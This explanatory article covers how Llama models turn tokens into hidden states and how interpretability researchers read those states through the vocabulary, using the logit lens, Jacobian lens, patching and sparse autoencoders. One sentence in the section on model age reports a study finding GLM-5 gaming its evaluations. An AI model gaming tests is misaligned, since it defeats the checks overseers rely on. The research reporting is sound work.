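# Reading the hidden states of Llama models through their own vocabulary

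## How a Llama model turns tokens into vectors and back into words

A large language model takes in text and puts out text, but nearly everything in between is arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such models, have several methods for turning those lists back into words. Many methods compare a list from the middle of the model with the model's vocabulary, much as the model does at the end to score candidates for the next word. Much of this work uses Llama, a family of language models that Meta has published since 2023 and whose parameters outsiders can download.

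Given some text, a Llama model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To write a paragraph, a program picks a piece according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) sets out the whole computation in about ten equations. We can see what the equations do by running a short prompt, "The capital of France is", through Llama-2 7B, the version of Llama 2 with about seven billion parameters.

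### From text to vectors

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, strings from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word usually has its own token, while a rare word is split into several. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) built the vocabulary for the first Llama models with byte-pair encoding, which starts from small units and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often. The tokenizer also splits every number into single digits, so "2023" becomes four tokens, and uses raw bytes for characters outside the vocabulary. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) kept the same tokenizer, with its 32,000 tokens. Suppose for simplicity that it cuts the example into five tokens, one per word.

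The model then looks up each token's row in a large table. The row is the token's input embedding, which in Llama-2 7B is a learned vector of 4,096 numbers. The table has 32,000 rows, so it holds about 131 million numbers in total. The lookup ignores context, so "is" gets the same row after "France" as it does anywhere else. It also ignores word order, because Llama adds no position vector to the embedding. Position enters later, inside the attention blocks, where the model rotates certain vectors by an amount that depends on the token's position.

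The model starts with five vectors, none of which contains information about its neighbours. Before the vector at "is" can help predict "Paris", the model has to add to it the information that the sentence is about a capital and that the country is France.

### Attention, feed-forward and the running sum

That work happens in a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2 7B), each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block.

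The attention block moves information from one token position to another. Its heads run in parallel, and each multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "is", a head takes the dot product of the query at "is" with the key at each position up to and including "is". (A dot product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results; it is large when the vectors point the same way.) The head divides these dot products by the square root of its width, converts them into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. If most of the weight falls on "France", the average consists mostly of what the value matrix extracted from the vector at "France". A last matrix combines the results of all the heads into one vector of 4,096 numbers. Later positions get a weight of zero,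 so the vector at "France" never contains anything from "is".

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Two matrices each map the vector to one that is typically three or four times as wide. The block passes one of the results through a smooth gating function, multiplies it by the other coordinate by coordinate, and uses a third matrix to bring the product back to 4,096 numbers.

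Neither block replaces the vector that was there before. Both add to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state, the vector that enters layer l at one token position. The attention block outputs a(l), and the feed-forward block outputs f(l). The feed-forward block runs after the attention block, so it works from h(l) + a(l). Each block takes a rescaled copy of the vector as input, but the sum itself is passed on without rescaling.

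After all 32 layers, the final hidden state is the sum of the input embedding, 32 attention outputs and 32 feed-forward outputs, 65 vectors in all. Each has 4,096 coordinates, because vectors of different lengths cannot be added. The hidden state therefore has the same width at every layer, which makes it at least possible to feed a middle-layer vector into the model's output step, as the logit lens method does.

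The name for this running sum, the residual stream, comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The paper proposes thinking of the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Blocks "read" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by adding their output, so a late layer can use what an early layer wrote even if none of the thirty layers between them uses it. The paper's experiments covered only toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, and its analysis left out normalisation, but the additive structure in Llama follows directly from the update rule.

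Whatever a block writes therefore stays in the stream until another block writes the opposite. For example, Sun and colleagues found that in Llama-2 7B, the feed-forward block of the second layer writes very large values into a handful of coordinates at a few token positions. These values stay almost unchanged until the feed-forward block of layer 31 adds nearly the same values with the opposite sign.

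### From the last hidden state to a word

After the last layer, the model rescales the final hidden state and compares it with every token in the vocabulary. The rescaling is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper form of an older method that also subtracted the mean. For a vector h with d coordinates,

RMS(h) = √( (1/d) Σᵢ hᵢ² )

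RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · hᵢ / RMS(h)

where g is a learned list of gains, one per coordinate. Take the vector (3, 4, 0, 0) with all gains equal to one. The mean of the squares is 25/4, its root is 2.5, and the result is (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). Starting from (6, 8, 0, 0) gives exactly the same answer. Multiplying a hidden state by any positive number leaves the output of RMSNorm unchanged, as Zhang and Sennrich show, so only the direction of the final hidden state affects the prediction, and its length drops out.

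Before the gains are applied, every rescaled vector has length √d, which is 64 in Llama-2 7B. The blocks take these rescaled copies of the residual stream as input, but the stream itself can grow or shrink with every addition. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) describes all the hidden states of Llama-2 as lying on a sphere of radius √d, which is right only for the rescaled copies.

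The comparison with the vocabulary uses the unembedding matrix, which has one row of 4,096 numbers for each of the 32,000 tokens. (Some models reuse the input embeddings for this purpose; others learn a separate table.) The score of token t, its logit, is the dot product of its row u(t) with the rescaled hidden state:

z(t) = u(t) · RMSNorm(h)

A logit can be high because the hidden state points along the token's row, or because the row is long. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the vocabulary:

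p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σₛ exp(z(s))

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Paris" is 4 higher than the logit for "Lyon", "Paris" is about 55 times as probable (e⁴ ≈ 55), whatever the other 31,998 logits are.

Since the final hidden state is a sum, each logit is a sum too. For example, multiplying the attention output of layer 20 by the gains, dividing it by RMS(h), and taking the dot product with the row for "Paris" gives that block's direct contribution to the "Paris" logit. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. However, RMS(h) depends on all 65 terms together, so removing one changes the scale of the rest.

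The model predicts the next token at every position at once. The final hidden state at "France" is used to score candidates for the word after "France", but only the prediction at "is" is used to continue the prompt. The hidden state at "is" starts as the embedding of "is" and, if the model answers correctly, ends as a vector that gives "Paris" the highest score. Because the vector starts out representing the current token and ends up predicting the next one, the unembedding matrix does not undo the embedding, despite its name. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers. It can only predict the next token from the current one, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. In their example, the embedding of "Barack" should score highly against the unembedding row for "Obama".

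### The sizes of the models

The Llama 2 and Llama 3 text models share this design and differ mainly in size. Wendler and colleagues list the dimensions for Llama 2. The layer counts and widths for the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3 come from Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and those for the two small Llama 3.2 models come from a model list in Meta's published code. The code gives the exact Llama 3 vocabulary size as 128,256 tokens, which the paper rounds to 128,000.

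| Model | Layers | Width (coordinates per hidden state) | Vocabulary (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 32,000 |
| Llama-2 13B | 40 | 5,120 | 32,000 |
| Llama-2 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 32,000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 128,256 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 3,072 | 128,256 |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 128,256 |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 128,256 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 128,256 |

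Llama-2 7B and Llama 3 8B have the same number of layers and the same hidden-state width of 4,096 coordinates, but Llama 3 8B uses those coordinates to score four times as many tokens.

### Concepts as directions

Researchers often say that a concept is a direction in the space of hidden states. They mean that blocks add a multiple of a unit vector v to the stream when the concept is present, and that later blocks detect the concept by taking the dot product of v with the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state is 3v + 2w, where v stands for "France" and w for "capital city". If v and w are perpendicular, the dot product with v is exactly 3, and w does not affect it.

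Each token in the vocabulary has a direction by construction. The direction for "Paris" is its row in the unembedding matrix, and the logit measures how far the rescaled final state extends along it. The architecture permits directions for other things, such as the past tense or the fact that a passage is computer code, but does not guarantee them, so whether a trained model has them is an empirical question.

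The reason to look at directions rather than single coordinates is that Llama's design gives no single coordinate a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, leaves a model's behaviour unchanged. The argument carries over to Llama because a rotation preserves a vector's length and, as Sun and colleagues note, the gains in RMSNorm can be merged into the next matrix. Training can still make particular coordinates stand out, as the enormous values in Llama-2 7B show.

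A space with 4,096 coordinates can have at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. The vocabulary alone exceeds that limit, with about eight unembedding rows per coordinate in Llama-2 7B and about 63 in Llama 3.2 1B. Most of these rows must therefore overlap with others to some degree, and so must any other concepts the model stores.

This works because high-dimensional spaces have room for many almost perpendicular directions. Suppose a coin flip sets each of a vector's d coordinates to +1 or −1. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors is typically around 1/√d, which is 1/64 for d = 4,096. The chance that its absolute value exceeds a tolerance ε is at most 2·exp(−ε²d/2), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. N vectors form about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that exceed the tolerance is less than one as long as N stays below exp(ε²d/4).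 For d = 4,096, a tolerance of 0.1 allows about 28,000 vectors. A tolerance of 0.15 allows about ten billion, with every pair within nine degrees of perpendicular.

When a model represents more concepts than it has coordinates, their directions interfere with each other. Suppose 100 concepts are active at once, each with strength 1, along random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The dot product with the direction of an absent concept should be zero, but its size will typically be around √(100/4,096), or 0.16, which is still easy to tell apart from 1. With 4,096 concepts active, the noise would be as large as the signal. A model can therefore hold many more directions than it has coordinates if it uses only a small share of them at any one position.

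Elhage and colleagues call this sharing superposition, and they expected it in the residual stream because so many components have to communicate through it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, each feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 inner units, which over 32 layers makes 112 units for every coordinate of the stream. The count shows pressure on the available space, but units are not concepts, and the count doesn't establish how many directions a Llama model uses. Overlap also affects the method of describing a hidden state by scoring tokens against it. If a state lies close to the row for one token, every token whose row points in nearly the same direction will also score well, even if it has nothing to do with what the model is computing.

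## Why researchers use Llama models to test reading tools

Researchers can't tell from the equations alone how often overlapping directions make a reading tool's output misleading. They have to run the tool on a trained model, change something inside the model, and check whether the tool's words still fit. This takes far more access than a chat window offers, and Llama became a common test subject largely because Meta gave outsiders that access to fairly capable models.

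### What a reading experiment requires

To check whether "Paris" can already be read from the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B as it processes "The capital of France is", a researcher first needs the hidden state at "is" after every layer. Counting the input embedding, that makes 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or about 270 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Storing these vectors for every token of a thousand-token document takes about 270 megabytes.

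Suppose a researcher runs the prompt "The capital of France is" and her tool shows "Paris" at layer 20. The model might not use whatever the tool picked up. To test this, she runs "The capital of Italy is", saves the hidden state at the same layer, and writes it into the France run. If the model now answers "Rome", later layers used something in that state. Researchers call this patching, and it requires changing a hidden state between two layers before the computation continues.

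Other experiments need gradients. The gradient of the "Paris" logit with respect to one hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers, each the rate at which the logit changes as one coordinate of the state changes. Software computes them all in one backward pass, which requires the weights of every layer between that state and the logit. The Jacobian lens uses derivatives of this kind to estimate the average effect of a middle-layer state on the final one.

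The model also has to stay the same. If its weights change between two runs, the researcher can't separate the effect of her patch from the effect of the update, and nobody else can repeat the experiment.

An ordinary text API takes in text and returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few top-scoring tokens. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) point out in *NNsight and NDIF* that commercial APIs don't give scientists the intermediate activations or gradients. Users also can't write a changed state back in, and the company decides when to replace or retire a model. Open weights remove these obstacles. Anyone who accepts the licence can download the trained parameters, and the downloaded copy doesn't change.

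### What the Llama releases offered

Researchers had models with open weights before 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in 2019, and much interpretability research used it. But the largest GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters, and a reading tool is hard to test on a model that can't do the task in question.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) studied facts that take two steps, such as the capital of the country that has the Sagrada Familia. The model has to get from the building to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. The word "Spain" never appears in the text, but a good reading tool should find it in the hidden states. Ni and Zou took most of their facts from a collection of 45,595 and counted a fact as known only if the model correctly completed the first step, the second step and the combined statement. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed on 9.2% of the facts, which would be about 4,200 from the collection.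 Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger model from Alibaba, passed on 8.7%, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it on 3.2%. The experiment could use only the facts a model knew, so even a fairly capable model leaves much less material than the size of the collection suggests.

Llama 2 also performed nearly as well as some commercial systems of its time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where random guessing scores 25%, Touvron and colleagues reported 68.9% for Llama-2 70B and 70.0% for GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored much higher, at 86.4%.

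Llama models of different sizes have nearly the same design, so a researcher who finds a pattern at layer 16 of a 32-layer model can check whether it appears around layer 40 of an 80-layer one. From Llama 2 on, most releases included a base model, which Meta trained only to predict text, and a chat version, which it trained further to follow instructions. The chat version starts from the base model's weights, so differences between their hidden states on the same text come from the extra training.

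| Release | Date | Sizes | Licence terms that bear on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | Non-commercial research only; access on application |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | Commercial use allowed, except for companies with over 700 million monthly users; no use of outputs to improve other language models |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8B, 70B | Much the same, plus naming rules for models built on Llama |
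| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Outputs may train other models, whose names must then begin with "Llama" if distributed |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | 1B, 3B; 11B and 90B with image input | No licence for the image models to people or companies based in the EU |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 70B, instruction-tuned only | As for Llama 3.1 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 109B and 400B, both with image input | The EU exclusion covers both models |

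Meta vetted applicants for the first LLaMA, but the weights spread online within about a week. Under the later licences, nearly any researcher could use the models, publish results and share modified versions. The ban on using outputs to improve other language models mainly affected projects that train one model on text from another, and Llama 3.1's licence replaced it with the naming rule. The European exclusion is a more serious obstacle because researchers in the EU have no licence for any Llama 4 model.

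Llama 4 also replaced the dense design of earlier Llama models with a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. About 17 billion parameters are active for each token, but the whole model has to be in memory. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller Llama 4 takes about 218 gigabytes, compared with 16 for Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone who wanted a small, dense Llama for experiments had to stay with Llama 3.

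### The tools that accumulated

Researchers once had to write custom code for each experiment and each model to read hidden states. TransformerLens, an open-source library, replaced much of that work with a single call that returns the logits and the model's internal activations. For years, the library fitted every supported architecture into one shared implementation. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, this meant that an analysis written once worked on every supported model, but much of each new architecture had to be reimplemented. Models that already had support were therefore the easy choice. Wang (2025), in *LogitLens4LLMs*, complained that implementations of the logit lens were still limited to GPT-2 and early Llama models, and built a version for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

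The nnsight library leaves the original model code in place and inserts the researcher's instructions between its steps. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate it on Llama-3.1-8B with the prompt "The truth is the". At layer 16, they set three of the feed-forward block's inner units to 10 at the last token, which makes the model produce a word with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". This intervention takes six lines of code in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, and three with nnsight.

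Larger models need more hardware than most university groups have. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, so just loading them requires at least eleven GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service from the same team, keeps large models loaded on its own machines. The researcher writes an nnsight experiment on a laptop, and the software sends it to the server as a graph of operations. The server runs the graph inside the model and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. NDIF offers free keys and lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 among its models, including 405B.

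Those libraries give access to the vectors. Other projects have published trained components for interpreting them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

h ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Here b is a fixed offset, the f's are the directions, usually called features, and nearly all of the a's are zero for any one hidden state. There are more features than the hidden state has dimensions, to allow for superposition. People or other language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Llama Scope, which He and colleagues published in 2024, covers every layer of Llama-3.1-8B with 256 of these networks, each with roughly 32,000 or 128,000 features. The interpretability company Goodfire trained one for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model on Neuronpedia at the time of the site's *fall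 update*.

Neuronpedia is a public website where people can browse such features and run reading tools without writing code. In 2026 it added the Jacobian lens, fitted with a library that Anthropic had published. Neuronpedia (2026) offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a 70B Llama. An independent project, jspace, has published its own lens for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted on 1,000 prompts. The file contains one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix per layer, about 540 million numbers in total, so it is small compared with the model and easy to share. With two independently fitted lenses for nearly the same model, researchers can check whether a surprising readout comes from the model or from the fitting process.

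Existing tools and published results keep older models in use. Ni and Zou took ready-made lenses for Llama and Qwen from Neuronpedia, but the site's Gemma lens was fitted to the base model, and they were studying the instruction-tuned version. They had to adapt the fitting code, check it against the original on another model, and fit a new lens on 100 text sequences. Sparse autoencoders take much more work, since someone has to train one for each layer of interest and then label thousands of features. A new model also has no earlier results to compare against. If a lens produces nonsense on Llama 3.1 8B, a researcher can look up what others saw at the same layer.

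The libraries no longer restrict researchers to Llama. Version 3.0 of TransformerLens (2026), released in April, supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models. Another recent tool, *vllm lens*, is designed for very large open models such as the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5, and its developers found it 8 to 44 times faster than the alternatives on a single GPU. Llama's remaining advantage is mostly the trained components and published results available for it.

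### What other open models offer

The biggest drawback of Llama as a research subject is limited access to its training data. Touvron and colleagues listed the sources and proportions for the first LLaMA. For Llama 2, they said little more than that the data contained two trillion tokens and came from public sources, not from Meta's products. Meta didn't release the data for Llama 3 either. This limits what researchers can conclude from a readout. Suppose "Paris" appears when a lens is applied to an early layer. The model may have combined "capital" with "France", or it may have completed a sentence it saw thousands of times in training. If researchers had the data, they could count how often that sentence occurs.

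Researchers can study how Pythia and OLMo models were trained as well as the finished models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained the Pythia models on a public dataset, feeding every size the same text in the same order, and saved 154 intermediate versions of each. A researcher can take a direction in the finished model and look for when it appeared during training. The largest Pythia has only 12 billion parameters, though, and the models date from 2023. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, also has open data, and its models are more recent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, includes a section on OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the training data for exact matches with a model's output. But fewer people have built tools for OLMo. According to the page for *olmo-3-7b-jlens*, Neuronpedia's lenses covered the base version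 of OLMo-3-7B and none of its later training stages.

Gemma comes closest to Llama in ready-made tools. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 includes sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models. Qwen has a wide range of sizes and newer releases. Neither family's training data is public, so neither is better than Llama for the "Paris" question. But either is now probably a better first choice than Llama for studying how one current model family behaves across sizes, because Llama's last small dense models came out in 2024.

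A model's age matters because some behaviour may appear only in more capable models. The developers of vllm lens cite a 2026 study that found GLM-5 gaming its evaluations, or scoring well in ways that defeat the tests' purpose. An 8B model from 2024 may not do this, in which case there would be no such behaviour for a tool to detect. Researchers were already studying weaker models than the best available before Llama's decline. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, although much better open models were available. They suspect that the cost and engineering effort of running large models partly explain this.

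### Whether findings carry over to other families

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an open question whether conclusions about one model family hold for others. Most studies cover only transformers, so they can't show whether a finding is specific to one model or true of many.

Ni and Zou's experiment is a useful test because they ran nearly the same procedure on four models. Each model first answered a two-step question correctly. Three scripted "peers" then gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. For the cases where the model switched to the peers' answer, Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens to check whether the original middle step, such as "Spain", was still among the top 100 tokens. Their score is the share of readouts with the middle step in the top 100, minus the share with an unrelated entity there.

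The score was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B-it, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A researcher who tested only Llama would have concluded that the middle step disappears when the model changes its answer, rather than nearly always surviving as it did in the small Qwen. But when Ni and Zou replaced the model's first answer with the words "(answer submitted)", Llama's score rose to 0.25 and Qwen3.5-4B's fell to 0.43. Much of the difference therefore depended on the transcript, so the first scores are not fixed properties of the model families. The groups of cases also differed a lot, since Llama switched on 90% of questions and Qwen3.5-4B on 8%.

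Even the rule for choosing which layers to read did not carry over between models. Ni and Zou set their first rule on Qwen3.5-4B, but Llama's readings never reached the rule's threshold. A second rule, which they wrote for the larger Qwen, worked for Llama but selected no layers in Gemma. A tool tuned on Llama is likely to have similar problems on other models.

Other results have held up better. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether the written labels on sparse-autoencoder features remain accurate when the same content appears in another language, script or wording. It uses Gemma 3 for the main experiments and Llama-3.1-8B, with the Llama Scope autoencoders, to check the results on a second model family. The general pattern was the same in both families, even though their autoencoders differ in training method and number of features. This is decent evidence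 for the pattern, although two families are a small sample.

Some differences come from choices that have little to do with what a model has learned. Llama 3 groups up to three digits, so it splits "2023" into "202" and "3", while Llama 2 uses four tokens. A vocabulary readout can only produce tokens, so the same calculation would look different in the two models even if their hidden states held the same information. Training data matters too. Wendler and colleagues looked for English as an internal language in Llama-2 models, which were trained mostly on English text.

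In recent work on larger models, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that most single units in large language models have one main job, and that researchers were wrong to blame superposition for the confusing units in earlier networks. His evidence comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, with similar results for Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Cammarata at length on his blog, thezvi, thinks the work is solid but oversold, and warns that the headline improvement over earlier estimates isn't based on a like-for-like comparison. If Cammarata is right about large models, studies of small or old ones may have underestimated how readable single units are. He has not shown that the same holds for the Llama models used in most reading experiments.

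### Where Llama stands in late 2026

After Llama 4, Meta turned to closed models and released its next flagship, Muse Spark, without weights. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the release of Muse Glimmer on 10 August as a partial return to openness. Glimmer is a dense model with 30 billion parameters, which Meta trained on the outputs of a larger model. Its licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no limit on the number of users and no naming rule. On 15 October, Meta also released weights for a version of Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and its licence has "limited commercial terms".

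Muse Glimmer looks like a more practical successor to Llama for this kind of research than Muse Spark Open. According to Digital Trends' *Meta’s new AI model runs entirely offline*, Muse Glimmer needs 64 gigabytes of video memory at full precision, which a single data-centre GPU can provide. Muse Spark Open would need about 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. But both models are only months old, and researchers haven't had time to produce nearly as many lenses, labelled features and results for either as they have for Llama.

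There appears to be no published count of how many interpretability papers now use Llama. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* puts the vast majority of past work in three groups: image models, BERT-style text models and GPT-style text models. The last group includes Llama if read broadly, but this grouping doesn't show Llama's share of the work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, collected over 200 papers but tagged them by method and by the part of the model studied.

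Individual studies suggest that Llama is now one of several model families that researchers use. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares 46 models, including base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Llama-3.1 8B, as well as Gemma models as recent as Gemma 4. Ni and Zou started with Qwen and planned to replicate their work on Llama. The study of feature labels started with Gemma and used Llama as a check.

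## What the residual stream holds from the first layer to the last

If a reading tool prints "Paris" for the hidden state at layer 20, the tool can't show on its own that layer 20 is a plausible place to find that word. Researchers also study what different depths contain by deleting layers and watching the final prediction, by patching, or by measuring the lengths of the vectors. They also train probes, small classifiers that learn to predict some property of the text from hidden states. Much of this evidence doesn't involve the unembedding matrix, so it can help check tools that use it.

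### Four proposed stages

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues propose that a language model's layers fall into four stages. They studied 16 models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Microsoft's Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. The largest has 6.9 billion parameters, and the two Llama models are the 1B and 3B versions.

| Stage | Proposed work of the layers | Main evidence |
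|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Damage from deleting the first layer; attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up properties of the text, such as which meaning of a word applies | Probes that do best in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those properties into candidates for the next token | Logit lens; feed-forward units that raise particular logits |
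| Residual sharpening | Push down unsuitable candidates | Units that lower particular logits; the effect of running late layers twice |

The proposal came from two interventions by Lad and colleagues, who deleted each layer in turn and, in separate runs, swapped neighbouring layers, so that layer 11, for example, ran before layer 10. A model still runs with a layer missing because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the hidden state passes unchanged to the next layer. The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions, but the damage varied greatly by layer. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm, and swapping did less than deletion, which suggests that neighbouring middle layers do partly interchangeable work. Deleting the first layer ruined every model's predictions and left the probability spread thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did the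 same to some models, though not to GPT-2. The detailed results cover four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, so they are only indirect evidence about Llama.

The evidence for the feature-building stage does include Llama. Lad and colleagues used a linear probe to predict, from a word's hidden states, whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. In Llama-3.2-3B, as in the other models, accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. But the best scores were only a little above 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

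Other tasks give a similar peak. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested hidden states on 32 text-embedding tasks, such as sorting texts by topic and matching sentences with similar meanings. Middle layers often did better than the last one, which makes sense if the last layers discard whatever doesn't help predict the next token.

The evidence for the prediction stage is less independent. Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens and found that its predictions became more confident from about the middle of the model. They also found "prediction neurons", feed-forward units whose output, multiplied by the unembedding matrix, strongly raises the logits of a few tokens. These neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common at roughly 85% of the model's depth. Both measurements use the unembedding matrix, so they can't confirm that the logit lens is accurate in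 the middle layers.

One experiment on GPT-2 XL is a partial exception. Lad and colleagues picked 32 units by their effect on the logits, but then trained probes on the units' activity to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of units predicted the ending better than any single unit, and some groups did better than the model's own top prediction. The information was therefore spread over several units, which is consistent with ensembling.

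To test the last stage, Lad and colleagues took a block of five layers and ran each layer twice in a row. They measured the entropy of the model's final output, which is low when a few tokens get most of the probability. Repeating layers from the second half of the model lowered the entropy in Llama-3.2-3B and in the other families. Repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. This test uses the model's real output, so it supports the idea of late sharpening without relying on a lens.

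### How the pieces of a word come together

The evidence on Llama is strongest for the early layers. Llama-2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. Since no position receives information from later ones, the model first has access to the whole word at "astern".

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly the second token of a two-token word attends to the first in Llama-2 7B, using 5,571 such words from Wikipedia text. Attention was high in the first two or three layers, then dropped by as much as 90%. Single-token words also attend to the token before them, but less in the early layers and more in the later ones. The pattern is consistent with the model copying the first token into the last position almost at once and making little use of it afterwards.

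Attention weights show only where information could have moved. To find out whether the last position comes to represent a word, Kaplan and colleagues made 10,000 nonwords by shuffling the pieces of 10,000 real words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. They classified each hidden state as a word or nonword by the labels of its four nearest neighbours among the training examples. Accuracy was little better than chance at first, rose between layers 2 and 6, reached 89% at layer 13, and fell slightly after layer 20. At the second-to-last piece of longer words, where the word is still incomplete, it reached only 61%. The pieces of real words also occur together more often than shuffled pieces do, but a classifier that had picked up only on common combinations should have done well one piece earlier too.

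The classifier separates words from nonwords but doesn't show which word a hidden state represents. To find this out, Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words into pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the hidden state at the last piece with the input embeddings of the whole vocabulary. At layer 15, the original word was the best match for more than 80% of these words. For words split by a typo, the figure was about 40%. This is a vocabulary readout, although it uses the input embeddings instead of the unembedding matrix. Its main advantage over most readouts is that the right answer is known in advance.

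Words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens have no embedding of their own to compare with a hidden state. Kaplan and colleagues tested these words by inserting the hidden state of the last token into a new prompt and asking the model to repeat the word twice. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2 7B produced the full word from this single vector 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state produced the full word. The model may handle those words some other way, or their hidden states may not work as input to the first layer.

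Kaplan and colleagues think the feed-forward blocks supply the word after attention has gathered its pieces. They tested this with questions about capital cities. Llama-2 7B answered 95% correctly when the country's name was one token and 88% when they split the name in two. They then found which feed-forward outputs at the last piece most resembled the whole name, and removed them. Accuracy fell to 41%, although the removal affected only about 5% of layers, or one or two out of 32. Removing the same number of randomly chosen outputs lowered it only to 74%.

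This experiment selects what to remove by comparing vectors with the vocabulary, but it measures the effect separately, by whether the model outputs the right capital. The early feed-forward blocks therefore write something that the model needs later, and resemblance to the whole word is a good guide to where they write it. Random removal alone lowers accuracy from 88% to 74%, so only the remaining 33-point difference can be attributed to the word itself.

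Kaplan and colleagues also used the merged hidden states to add new vocabulary entries to Llama-2 7B. They mapped the states into the spaces of the input embeddings and the unembedding rows, then refined the new entries with a short training run that kept the model's other weights fixed. On Wikipedia text, the model with the new entries predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original. Entries made by averaging the embeddings of a word's pieces gave 47.3%, so the merged state contains something about the word that the average lacks.

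### Token erasure

As the whole word becomes available at its last token, its pieces become harder to identify. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At each layer, separate probes used a token's hidden state to predict that token, each of the three tokens before it, and the next token. The probes choose among all the tokens in the vocabulary, but they use their own learned weights instead of the unembedding matrix.

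The researchers tested the probes on factual prompts about subjects such as *Star Wars*. At "Wars", the last token of the name, accuracy on both "Wars" and "Star" dropped sharply in the early layers. Most other tokens, including "Star", showed no such drop. The drop also appeared at the ends of multi-token words and of names in Wikipedia articles.

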